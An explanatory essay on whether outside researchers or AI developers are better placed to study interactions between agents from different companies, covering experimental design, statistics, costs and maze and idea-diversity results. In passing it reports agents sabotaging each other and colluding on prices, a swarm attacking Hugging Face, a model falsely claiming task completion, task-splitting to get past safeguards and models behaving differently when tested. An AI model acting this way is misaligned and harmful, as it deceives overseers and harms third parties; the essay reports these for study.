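# Are outside researchers better placed to study how AI agents from different companies interact?

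## What is claimed, and about which experiments?

AI agents that act for different people and firms have begun to deal with one another directly. Suppose a hotel needs four hundred chairs. It gives a budget and a delivery date to a purchasing agent that runs on a model from OpenAI, and the furniture maker responds through a sales agent that runs on a model from Google DeepMind. The agents exchange offers and either agree on a price or fail to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each test how their own model bargains, but the outcome depends on both models. Some people who work on AI safety argue that researchers at universities and nonprofits are better placed to study these interactions than any one of the companies that train the models.

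A developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Outside researchers work at universities, nonprofits or independent groups rather than for a developer. An agent is a model given tools and instructions so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies memory, tools and instructions. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the hotel or the furniture maker. Verbs such as "bargain" and "collude" describe patterns in what agents do, and Reid and colleagues caution that they imply nothing about human-like intent.

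The number of principals a group of agents has is separate from the number of developers whose models it uses. The argument about outsiders concerns mixed groups, whose agents run on models from different developers, rather than same-model groups, whose agents all run on one model. If the hotel and the furniture maker had both bought agents that run on the same Anthropic model, two principals with opposed interests would meet in a same-model group, and Anthropic could reproduce the whole encounter by itself. A single firm may also run a mixed group, using one company's model to write software and another's to check it. A group that uses two different models from one developer fits neither definition, but it is treated here as a same-model group because one company controls both models.

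Mixed groups of agents are not yet the norm, so research on them is partly about a situation that has yet to arrive. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research proposals, most current multi-agent deployments have one principal, and agents of different principals are only beginning to share digital infrastructure. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026), which proposes systems that combine agents from several developers, describes a market in which a few developers build their own self-contained systems.

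A cross-developer experiment is a study in which agents that run on models from at least two developers interact, so that one developer's model has to respond to what another's has just done. Many studies that cover several companies' models instead give each model the same task separately and compare the scores. If a hotel had five models each bargain against the same scripted seller, it would learn which of them haggles best against that script, but nothing about how any of them fares against a seller that adapts.

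Some studies appear to pass this test but do not. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), for example, covers 5,280 simulated episodes, and in 576 of them the researchers varied which model filled each of three roles in a workflow. An episode ended once the planning agent had successfully delegated the task, so the specialist models further down never ran. The researchers therefore treat the result as a measure of how much the choice of planner matters, and they decline to treat it as evidence about interaction among different models.

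Interaction alone does not make an experiment. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which models pursue a goal for one to three weeks and every few weeks may choose their own goals. The article compares the project to a field site and says it is not a controlled experiment. Observation of this kind can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. An experiment keeps the task fixed and changes the partner, so that the researcher can attribute a difference in the outcome to the partner.

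### How a group of agents can fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable.

- Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal and still fail to fit their actions together. Two models that had learned opposite national rules for giving way to emergency vehicles failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, against 2 of 40 for models without that training.
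- Conflict occurs when agents' goals differ in part and they reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them at no cost to the others. In simulations of shared fisheries, pastures and industrial pollution, even the most advanced of 15 language models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time.
- Collusion is cooperation where cooperation is unwanted, as in a market. After German petrol stations adopted adaptive pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in places with two competitors.

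These examples show that the failures happen, but they provide little evidence on whether mixing developers makes them more likely. The driving test used two versions of a single OpenAI model, and the petrol stations used software much simpler than today's agents. The models are also old. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating. They don't expect this for conflict and collusion, because those problems come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing them.

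According to the report, making each agent safe on its own is not enough. The report calls an agent aligned if it acts according to its principal's values and preferences. Suppose an assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This serves the user well. But if every diner's assistant does the same, the restaurants fill up with reservations that nobody means to keep, and the diners end up worse off than if no assistant had done this. No agent has malfunctioned, and testing any one of them would have found nothing wrong. Hammond and colleagues make the very strong general claim that even capable, aligned agents with closely similar objectives can produce disastrous outcomes together.

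Models that are harmless individually can also be dangerous in combination. Hammond and colleagues recount an experiment by Jones and co-workers in which an adversary divided malicious tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards, Claude 3 Opus, and a weaker model, Llama 2 70B, whose safeguards the researchers had defeated. When the task was to generate vulnerable code, each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, while the combination succeeded 43% of the time. Anthropic trained one of these models and Meta the other, so neither company would have seen the result by testing only its own model. The experiment is therefore close to the kind at issue here, although the adversary assigned the tasks and the models did not negotiate with each other.

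Real incidents point the same way. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that safety properties often fail to carry over from individuals to groups, citing the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in 2026. In its published reasoning, one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But all of these agents came from one developer, which could have studied them together without outside help. Some of the most vivid evidence that groups of agents misbehave therefore supports research on groups in general more than cross-developer experiments in particular.

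Such experiments are useful only if three conditions hold, whoever runs them. First, systems from several companies must remain influential, because if one pulled far ahead, its character would decide nearly everything. Second, individual agents must be reliable enough that trouble comes mainly from their interactions rather than their separate malfunctions. Third, capable agents must not solve all their coordination problems on their own. None of these conditions is certain. Someone who expects a single system to dominate will see little point in asking who should study the chair negotiation.

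### The argument and the main objection

The argument for outsiders has no single author. Its parts lie in several documents written for other purposes. Put together they run as follows:

1. A single developer has weak incentives to study how its agents behave with other companies' agents.
2. Contracts and rivalry hinder a developer that wants to do so.
3. Outside researchers can reach every company's models.
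4. Outside researchers are neutral between the companies.
5. Therefore outside researchers are better placed to run cross-developer experiments.

Hammond and colleagues argue that many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, in which everyone would benefit from the work but no one would benefit enough to do it alone. They expect private companies to do too little unless common rules bind them. The Cooperative AI Foundation predicts that market forces will address some problems but not others, and its funding call does not let for-profit companies lead projects. Developers are still involved in the field. Google DeepMind helps fund the call, and several of Hammond's co-authors worked there.

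Anthropic has also run its own experiments. For *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), its researchers told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents took one another's interference for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage each other's work. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers and a private channel between them, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic notes that agents in the wild presumably "won't all be Claudes". Developers do study groups of agents, so the premise about incentives is more plausible in a narrower form, which is that developers may see less reason to pay for research involving a competitor's product.

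The argument assumes that developers face contractual and commercial obstacles to studying each other's agents. Each developer publishes terms of service, which a rival must accept to buy access. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers may need to coordinate their safety tests because their agents could interact in the world, and that concern for commercial secrets could hinder this coordination. They do not document a case of this happening.

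Access is the most concrete of the four premises. Outsiders can use closed models only through the developer's products, licensed hosts or an API, which lets them send requests to a model on someone else's computers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model within the terms of its licence. A university group with accounts at several developers can connect the hotel's agent to the furniture maker's in an afternoon. But the group can connect only released models, which may lag behind those the developers use internally, and it depends on the developers' goodwill. That dependence would lessen if developers offered a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test models in good faith under stated rules. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), few companies actively protect such research.

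The same policy brief gives neutrality as the reason for having third-party research at all, saying that companies should not "grade their own homework". The problem is worse in a cross-developer experiment, because a developer would also be assessing a rival's agent. If the chair negotiation broke down and OpenAI reported that Google DeepMind's agent was to blame, few readers would take its word. Outside researchers have no competing product, though they may have a sponsor. Funding from Google DeepMind does not in itself compromise a project, but the researchers should declare it.

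One can accept most of these premises, including that outsiders can connect the agents, and still doubt that outsiders know which situations to reproduce. The outcome for the hotel may depend on how it worded the budget rule, which purchasing software the agent can operate and what the agent has stored from earlier orders. Researchers who have never seen such a deployment will have to invent these details, and their finding may hold only for the invented setup. This is a concern about external validity, the extent to which a result carries over from the test to the world. Funders of outside research share it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* calls the need for realistic and reproducible test environments a bottleneck for work on agents with several principals, and invites proposals for determining when to trust a simulation's conclusions.

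Developers hold records of agents at work, and they may also know undisclosed, cheaper ways of running many agents at once. But their view is partial. Hammond and colleagues point out that other developers, as well as third parties, may be unable to get information about deployed agents. OpenAI's records of the chair negotiation might contain every offer from both sides, but they would not contain the furniture maker's instructions to its agent or the lowest price the furniture maker would have accepted.

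### Better placed in what sense?

A team has an absolute advantage in a task if it can do more of it than another team in the same time. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less other work to do the task. A team can have one advantage without the other, as in this example with invented numbers. Each row gives the number of studies of each kind that a team could finish in a year if it did only that kind.

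| Team | Single-model studies | or cross-developer studies | Cost of one cross-developer study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 12 | 4 | 3 single-model studies |
| Outsiders | 3 | 3 | 1 single-model study |

The lab is faster at both kinds of study. Suppose the world needs three cross-developer studies this year. If the lab does them, they take three quarters of its year and leave time for three single-model studies. The outsiders do three more single-model studies, for a total of six. If the outsiders do the cross-developer studies instead, the lab completes all twelve of its single-model studies, which is twice as many. This assumes that the lab would spend the time it saves on other safety research, and that a study is worth the same whoever runs it.

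Changing the numbers shows which premises affect the conclusion. If negotiations over access cut the lab's output from four cross-developer studies to two, the lab gives up six single-model studies for each one, and the case for outsiders grows. The objection about realism weakens that case. If only one in four of the outsiders' experiments produced findings that held in real deployments, while all of the lab's did, the outsiders would give up four single-model studies for each useful result and the lab three, so the comparative advantage would pass to the lab. At one in three, neither team would have the advantage. Weak incentives do not change which team has the advantage, but a lab may well decline the work even when it does.

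## How is a cross-developer experiment designed, and what does it cost?

How much other research a team gives up to run a cross-developer study depends on how large the study has to be. Two published designs give an idea of the range. In *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025), pairs of models had to find their way through small mazes by exchanging messages, with a limit of 50 turns. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of coding agents had to add features to the same program, and each agent could take up to 100 actions, such as editing a file or running a command.

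### From task to transcript

The researcher needs a task that requires both agents and has an outcome a program can check. In the maze study, each agent received a map that hid about half the cells, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. Both agents had to agree on each step. Because one model can also solve a maze alone, Davidson and colleagues tested each model alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps. If a model does worse with two partial maps than with the full one, the drop is caused by splitting the information. If it does even worse when working with a copy of itself, the further drop is caused by the collaboration.

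Khatua and colleagues wanted tasks closer to paid work, so they wrote 652 of them around 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, the two agents had to add different features that were compatible but touched overlapping code. Neither design would suit the hotel and the furniture maker, whose agents want different prices. Davidson and colleagues avoided negotiation because it gives agents a reason to withhold information and deceive, but that incentive makes it useful for studying conflict or collusion. Any task should be moderately difficult, because the choice of partner can make little difference if nearly every pair succeeds or nearly every pair fails.

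The size of the study depends on the number of models. With n models, there are n self-pairings, in which a model meets a copy of itself, and n(n−1)/2 cross-pairings. Five models, one from each of five developers, give 5 self-pairings and 10 cross-pairings. A group of four drawn from the same five models, with repeats allowed, has 70 possible compositions, only 5 of which use a single model. If the four agents also have four different jobs, there are 625 ways to assign the models. Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models alone and with copies of themselves, but testing every mixed pair would have required 496 cross-pairings, so they used a selection of models from five developers for those tests.

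Every model should run in the same scaffold, since otherwise the study compares software as well as models. Khatua and colleagues ran all five of their models in the same open-source framework, with the same messaging tool and limit on actions. Equal treatment is harder to arrange at the API, where a chat model receives its input as messages with role labels: system messages set the rules, user messages come from the person it serves, and assistant messages are its own earlier replies. There is no label for another company's agent. If the researcher passes on the partner's words as a user's, the model may become too agreeable, because developers train models to help users. If the researcher pastes in the whole dialogue as a transcript, the model receives a kind of input its developer did not optimise it for. Davidson and colleagues used user messages with a prefix that marked the words as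 another agent's, and explained this in the system message. Without this step, researchers studying negotiation might mistake deference to users for generosity towards a rival's agent.

Settings need the same care. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort for that model, from low to max. Other developers' levels need not correspond to these, so the researcher can only fix a level for each model, report it, and perhaps repeat part of the study at another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the behaviour under study, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variation that repeated sampling cannot remove.

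Researchers should randomly assign which model buys, which sells, and which speaks first. Otherwise, an advantage of being the buyer could be mistaken for an advantage of the model in that role. In the maze study, a mixed pair's score could depend on which model opened the dialogue, so researchers should report both orders separately. Testing both arrangements takes more runs. From a pool of six software features, Khatua and colleagues got 15 tasks for a model working with its own copy, but 30 for two different models, since either model can take either of the two features in a task.

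Researchers also have to decide what to tell the agents about each other. Davidson and colleagues told every agent that its partner was another model. A study could also name the partner's developer, sometimes incorrectly. If the hotel's agent bargains differently when told that a copy of itself is selling the chairs, whoever the real seller is, then it is responding to the label. It is responding to what the seller does if its bargaining changes with the real seller, regardless of the label.

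A pilot should come before the main run. Davidson and colleagues found that Cohere's command-a sometimes reported finishing the maze when it had not, and by then the experiment was too large for them to change the instructions. In the main run, all pairings should face the same scenarios, in an order shuffled across pairings. To help explain a result, researchers can also replace one model partway through a dialogue. Davidson and colleagues did this while keeping the first two, four, six or eight turns fixed, to test how much the opening matters.

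For the coding tasks, scoring was largely mechanical: Khatua and colleagues merged the two agents' changes and ran the tests for both features. The maze agents could write however they liked, so a third model had to extract the agreed route from each transcript. This is a particular problem in cross-developer work, because the grader may favour models from its own developer. Davidson and colleagues used an OpenAI model, repeated the grading with a second OpenAI model and one from Google, and found no sign of favouritism. The scoring still had some errors. Their program failed to recognise one way of writing coordinates, which accounted for the failures of OpenAI's gpt-5 in the standard mazes. Readers cannot find errors like this in a table of averages, which is the best reason to publish the transcripts, along with the prompts, settings, model names and dates.

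### The mixing effect

Let y be the mean outcome of a pairing on a scale from 0 to 1. The mixing effect compares two different models, A and B, with the average of their self-pairings:

d = y(AB) − [y(AA) + y(BB)] / 2

Suppose two copies of A agree on a price for the chairs in 80% of runs, two copies of B in 60%, and A and B together in 55%. The same-model pairs average 70%, so d = 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15, which means the mixed pair's agreement rate is 15 percentage points below that average.

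A gap in ability can make d negative even when two companies' models don't clash. Suppose a task succeeds only if both agents do their half, and A does its half 90% of the time and B 50%. Two copies of A succeed in 81% of runs, two copies of B in 25%, and the mixed pair in 45%. The average of the self-pairings is 53%, so d is −0.08, although neither model responds to the other. Pairing a strong and a weak model from one developer is a sensible control. If d is about the same there, the difference in developer has added nothing. Davidson and colleagues ran pairings both within and across developers, which makes this comparison possible.

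One model can also take most of the gain from the other when d is zero. Suppose the hotel would pay up to $120 a chair and the furniture maker would accept as little as $80, so a deal creates $40 of gain to divide. Let y be the share of that gain that the two sides realise together. Two copies of A settle at $100, and so do two copies of B. When A buys from B the price is $82, and when A sells to B it is $118. Every pair reaches a deal, so y is always 1 and d is 0, yet A takes $38 of the $40 whenever it deals with B. The average price doesn't reveal this either, because over both roles it is still $100. The researcher therefore has to report what each model gained in each role and against each partner, along with conduct such as false statements and broken promises.

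### How many runs are enough?

Models' replies vary between runs, so a small study may miss a real effect or report one that does not exist. An outcome between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, reached when half the runs score 0 and half score 1. With m runs per pairing, the mixed pair therefore adds at most 0.25/m to the variance of the estimated d. Each self-pairing adds at most a quarter of that, because the formula halves its mean, so the total is at most 0.375/m.

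By convention a study should have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the chosen size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test. These two requirements correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors. To detect d = 0.1, the researcher needs

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.375 / 0.1² ≈ 294

runs per pairing. The fifteen pairings of five models then take about 4,410 runs. With 100 runs per pairing the study could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.17, while an effect of 0.05 would require nearly 1,200. Davidson and colleagues ran each self-pairing 100 times and each mixed pairing at least 50 times. For a plain success-or-failure outcome, 50 mixed runs give a detectable d of about 0.22 in the worst case. That is enough to find large effects, but not to rule out moderate ones.

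The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of one scenario are not, because some chair orders are easy to agree on whichever agents are bargaining. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, gives the standard correction, which is to multiply the variance by 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them. If a researcher ran 49 scenarios six times each and ρ were one third, the 294 runs would carry as much information about a pairing's average as 110 independent ones. Adding scenarios is better than repeating the same ones, because 294 runs of a single chair order would teach the researcher very little about bargaining beyond that order.

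Using the same scenarios for every pairing recovers some precision. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across scenarios, and any two pairings' rates have a correlation of 0.5, applying his method to d reduces the requirement from 294 runs to about 245.

Testing ten cross-pairings again increases the number of runs needed. If there were no real effect and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for this across all pairwise comparisons, including those a user might prefer not to report. Under the strictest step of one such correction, a result must be significant at 0.5% rather than 5%, which takes about 500 runs per pairing, or 7,500 in all.

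More runs can't make up for a small number of models. *GYROval* argues that to generalise about models, the analyst has to treat each model as one cluster of observations. The paper cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, and warns that with 11 to 20 models a nominal 5% test produces false alarms 8% to 12% of the time. A study of five models can establish how those five behave together, but not that agents from different companies generally cooperate worse than copies of one model do.

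### What the runs cost

Developers charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually a word or part of one, and they charge more for output tokens, which the model writes, than for input tokens, which it reads. If a run takes 40 calls, 20 to each agent, with 4,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per call, it uses 160,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the run would cost $0.64 for input and $0.40 for output, or $1.04 in total, and 4,410 runs would cost about $4,600.

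These were typical prices for strong models in late 2026. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists them for Claude Opus 5.5, and Google Cloud lists the same prices for Gemini 4 Argon from December 1. OpenAI charges twice as much for GPT-6.2 Astra and half as much for GPT-6.2 Sol.

| Price per million tokens (input / output) | Models at this price | One run | 4,410 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $2.08 | $9,173 |
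| $4 / $20 | Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | $1.04 | $4,586 |
| $2 / $10 | GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.52 | $2,293 |
| $0.10 / $0.50 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.026 | $115 |

A run that pairs models from different rows costs the average of the two. At the $4 and $20 rates, the stricter design with 7,500 runs costs $7,800.

The number of tokens is harder to predict than the price. Each call includes the dialogue so far, so the input grows with every turn. Davidson and colleagues give the average input as K(T − 1)/2 tokens for messages of K tokens and a dialogue of T turns, excluding the fixed instructions. With 40 turns, an average input of about 4,000 tokens implies messages of only 200 tokens. The other 300 of the example's 500 output tokens would then be reasoning that the partner never sees. If the messages ran to 500 tokens, the average input would be 9,750 tokens and the run would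 cost $1.96. Reasoning can add more than that, because Google bills a model's thinking tokens as output. If each call used 3,000 thinking tokens on top of the original 500 output tokens, the study would cost about $15,000.

Discounts can lower the cost. Anthropic charges half price for requests that can wait, but this is awkward for a negotiation. An agent cannot answer an offer it has not received, so the researcher would have to submit one turn of every dialogue at a time, in forty successive batches. Caching suits a negotiation better. When a new request begins with text that Opus 5.5 has recently processed, Anthropic charges a twentieth of the usual input price for that text. If 3,500 of the 4,000 input tokens in each call came from the cache and the researcher paid to store the other 500, the cost of a run would fall from $1.04 to about $0.53.

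Long agentic tasks raise the cost much more. Suppose two coding agents each use all 100 actions allowed in CooperBench, and every action adds 1,000 tokens to the agent's history, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. (These token counts are invented.) Because each agent rereads its history before every action, the two read nearly 10 million tokens in total. At the $4 and $20 rates, a run costs about $42 without caching, and 4,410 runs cost about $183,000. With caching, a run costs about $5 and the study about $22,000. The agents also need isolated workspaces, but these are cheap. OpenAI rents its smallest for $0.03 per 20-minute session, so two per run would add under $300 to the whole study if each run finished within the session.

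For the short negotiation, the API bill is probably less than a month of a researcher's pay. Most of the cost is in writing hundreds of scenarios and checking the scores. *CooperBench* had eight of its authors, all with experience in software engineering, write its features, tests and model solutions. Money therefore gives a lab little advantage over a university group when the agents only talk. It matters more when they work for hours with tools, since a lab can run its own agent in each pair without paying list prices. Davidson and colleagues, whose study produced tens of thousands of transcripts, thought replicating it would probably be too expensive for many labs and practitioners.

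### What can spoil the result

A developer may change a model during the study unless the researcher runs it from downloaded weights. Some model names don't refer to a fixed version. OpenAI, for example, states that two names in its cybersecurity programme will move to newer models as it releases them. Suppose a researcher runs all the self-pairings in the first week and all the mixed pairings in the third, and an update in between raises every score by 0.05. The study would report a mixing effect of 0.05 where none exists. Shuffling the order of the runs makes the update affect all pairings about equally, so it mostly cancels out of d. It also helps to record the date of every call and to repeat a few fixed tests at the beginning and end.

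A scaffold can favour one model even when it is identical for all of them, because prompts refined on one developer's model may suit that model best. Developers may also add instructions that outsiders cannot see, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether their prompts conflicted with any. One partial check is to write several versions of the prompts, refine each on a different model, and see whether d persists across versions.

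A developer or cloud host may filter what goes into a model and what comes out, and a study of collusion or deception is likely to trigger the filter. If it stops 30 of a pairing's 294 runs and the researcher counts them as failures, y can fall by 0.10, the same size as the effect the study was designed to detect. If the researcher drops them instead, the remaining runs are no longer a fair sample. The researcher should therefore report the stopped runs separately and calculate d both ways. Filtering may also depend on how the researcher accesses the model. Khatua and colleagues reached GPT-5 through its developer's API and Claude through Google's cloud, and ran two open-weight models themselves, so they could not assume that every model was filtered in the same way.

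Outside researchers may also be unable to see much of a model's reasoning. Davidson and colleagues measure efficiency using only the messages that agents exchanged, because developers do not always expose thinking tokens. In the chair negotiation, the transcript might show the seller's agent promising delivery by March and later refusing it. Without the reasoning, the researcher cannot easily tell whether the agent planned this from the start or lost track of the date. The researcher can still measure the outcome but cannot explain it as well. A developer has an advantage here, but only for its own model.

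Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would at work. The instructions in the maze study described the task as a timed game that would count towards a leaderboard. This probably does little harm in a study of whether two agents can agree on coordinates, but it is far more serious in a study of whether they will fix prices, because a model that has learned to avoid misconduct in tests might not avoid it in a real market. Researchers can run the same negotiation in a plainly artificial form and in one with realistic documents and software, and compare the results. If d changes, the setting matters, but if it stays the same, the models may have recognised both versions as tests.

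## Do agents behave differently with partners from another company?

A developer can test its model with copies of itself without anyone's permission. If those tests predicted how mixed groups behave, cross-developer experiments would add little, and it would hardly matter who ran them. Checking this requires results on the same task from the mixed group and from a same-model group for each model in it. Few studies have both. The maze study by Davidson and colleagues, which hid about half of the map from each agent, comes closest.

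### Partners in a maze

Four of the study's six authors work at Microsoft Research and the other two at EPFL, a Swiss university. The lead author did the research during a Microsoft internship. Microsoft trains AI models, and one of them, phi-4, was among the 32 in the study. Some of the best evidence on how different companies' models work together therefore comes partly from a developer's own researchers, which counts against the premise that developers have little incentive to study this. Microsoft may be a special case, since it also sells access to OpenAI's models.

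Davidson and colleagues scored how far each pair got towards the goal. If the shortest route had eight steps and the pair's last valid position was two steps from the goal, the score was (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A pair that reached the goal scored 1, and a pair that ended further from the goal than it began scored below 0.

With the full map, half of the models solved nearly every maze alone. About a third did significantly worse alone when they had to combine two partial maps, and almost every model did worse when it had to work with a copy of itself. In one dialogue between two copies of xAI's grok-3, the first agent gave coordinates with the row first, and the second read them with the column first. The start, (1,1), and the goal, (5,5), are the same in either order, so the mistake was not obvious at first. Two copies of one model can fail to share a convention, just as one might expect of models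 from different companies with different habits.

The clearest result for unlike partners is that their joint score varied with which one went first. Of two OpenAI models, o3 is strong at solving mazes with a partner and gpt-4.1-mini is weak. Together they scored 0.77 (±0.04) when o3 opened the dialogue and 0.62 (±0.06) when gpt-4.1-mini did. If the runs were independent, the difference of 0.15 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

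The opening messages suggest a reason. When o3 opened a dialogue with a copy of itself, it proposed a coordinate system, fixed the starting position and asked for the cells it could not see. The opening message from gpt-4.1-mini mostly just explained the map's symbols. When o3 replied to gpt-4.1-mini, it partly copied its partner's format and looked for the next step instead of reconstructing the whole map.

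Davidson and colleagues tested this by swapping models partway through a dialogue. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of two copies of gpt-4.1-mini and of two copies of Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite. When o3 joined two weak agents later, it helped less the longer they had already been talking. If this carried over to the hotel and the furniture maker, the result might depend as much on which agent wrote first as on which companies had trained them.

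However, o3 and gpt-4.1-mini are both OpenAI models, so OpenAI could have found this particular effect by itself. The same ordering effect also appeared in pairs from different developers. Researchers need a second company's model to show that these mixed pairs do something that pairs from one developer don't, and three of the study's results are relevant to that question.

The first involves gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-4.1-mini, which did worse together than either did with a copy of itself. The mixing effect, which is the mixed pair's score minus the average of the two self-pairings, was therefore negative. A gap in ability alone can also make it negative, but the mixed pair would then normally score between the two self-pairings. A score below both suggests that the two models interfered with each other. However, this is one pairing out of many, and some will look bad by chance when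 each has as few as 50 runs.

In the second result, gemini-2.5-flash-lite's score did not improve when it worked with OpenAI's gpt-4.1, a stronger model, but it did well with gemini-2.5-flash, another Google model. This looks like an advantage for models from the same developer, but a shared developer cannot be the whole explanation, because Google's most capable model in the study, gemini-2.5-pro, did worse with gemini-2.5-flash-lite than gemini-2.5-flash did. Davidson and colleagues note that gemini-2.5-pro wrote very short messages, which caused no problems when it worked with a copy of itself but made it harder to work with weaker partners. The amount of information a model gives its partner may therefore matter more than which company trained it.

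In the third result, by contrast, Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4 did better with gemini-2.5-flash and with gpt-4.1 than any of the three did with a copy of itself, although the differences were within the margin of error. Part of this apparent benefit may come from the scoring. Two copies of claude-sonnet-4 sometimes got stuck confirming a move they had already agreed on, which is a real failure. At other times they split up to explore the maze separately, which the instructions arguably allowed but the scoring program could not handle. Splitting up therefore lowered their score and made the mixed pairs look better by comparison.

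Different models also disagreed more. For this analysis, Davidson and colleagues took 50 dialogues from each of 53 pairings of 13 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and had two models label the disagreements. The odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. For example, if different models disagreed in half of their dialogues, copies would disagree in about 38%. When copies disagreed, they were as likely as different models to argue about strategy or about how to describe the maze. Pairs from one developer disagreed slightly less often than pairs from two developers.

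Disagreement can be useful. xAI's grok-3-mini stayed close to its own high score with weaker partners from other companies, seemingly in part because it challenged wrong moves. In one dialogue, gemini-2.5-flash wrongly objected to a move grok-3-mini had proposed. The grok agent went back over that part of the map with its partner and asked whether it now agreed. The Gemini agent accepted the correction. Counting every disagreement as a failure would have lowered this pair's score for behaviour that helped it.

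The maze study shows that a model's partner matters. It is weaker evidence that the partner's developer matters, because Davidson and colleagues chose which mixed pairs to run, and their main results describe particular pairings rather than an average effect of mixing companies. The models are also old. The best of them, OpenAI's gpt-5, lost almost nothing by working with a copy of itself, even in 10×10 mazes. Newer models may find mazes of this size too easy for the results to show much about partners.

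### Do mixed groups produce more varied ideas?

A firm might combine models from several companies, hoping to get a wider range of ideas. Two studies from 2026 compared same-model groups with mixed groups to test this, and got different results.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a research topic and then write a proposal. The researchers work at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. Most groups ran on one model, but an appendix describes groups of three in which the first agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, the second on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the third on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

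They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set of proposals contains. It starts from a table of how similar each proposal is to every other. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table divided by the number of proposals, the score is

V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A set of fifty proposals has a Vendi score of 1 if they are all identical and 50 if they are all entirely unrelated. If 25 contained one suggestion and the other 25 contained an unrelated one, the score would be 2. When five experts compared pairs of sets by eye, the Vendi score matched their judgement 87% of the time.

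The table gives the average score per topic for groups that ran only on DeepSeek-V3 and for mixed groups. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large if mixing had no effect.

| Agents' roles | Mixed sessions | DeepSeek-V3 only | Mixed | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior researchers from different fields | 5 topics × 25 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 0.0003 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 5 topics × 25 | 2.29 | 2.62 | 0.07 |
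| First-year PhD students | 5 topics × 25 | 2.76 | 2.64 | 0.63 |
| First-year PhD students, larger test | 20 topics × 50 | 2.76 | 3.40 | <0.0001 |

Mixing clearly helped the senior researchers and may have helped the groups with a leader. For the students, the small test showed no gain, but in the larger one the mixed groups had more varied ideas on 19 of 20 topics. Chen and colleagues conclude from the small test that groups of equals gain nothing from mixing, but their larger test deserves more weight because it had twice as many proposals for each of the same 20 topics. The small test also compared 25 mixed proposals per topic with what appear to be 50 from DeepSeek-V3, and a smaller set will usually contain fewer distinct ideas.

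Neither test measures the effect of mixing models, because Chen and colleagues did not run groups made only of GPT-4o or only of Claude Sonnet 4 in this comparison. If all-GPT-4o groups had scored 3.5 and all-Claude groups 4.2 (both numbers are invented), the three same-model scores would average about 3.5, slightly above the mixed groups' 3.4. The whole gain would then have come from replacing DeepSeek-V3 with models that produce more varied ideas. The closest check is imperfect because it used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was not in the mixture. Student groups that ran only on GPT-5.1 scored 2.87, about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which makes it a little more plausible that the mixture itself added something.

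The baselines also appear inconsistent. One comparison in the appendix implies a score of about 1.66 for DeepSeek-V3 groups without distinct roles, while the paper reports about 3.09 elsewhere for what appears to be the same condition. This does not directly affect the four rows above, but someone should rerun the baselines before relying on the size of the gain.

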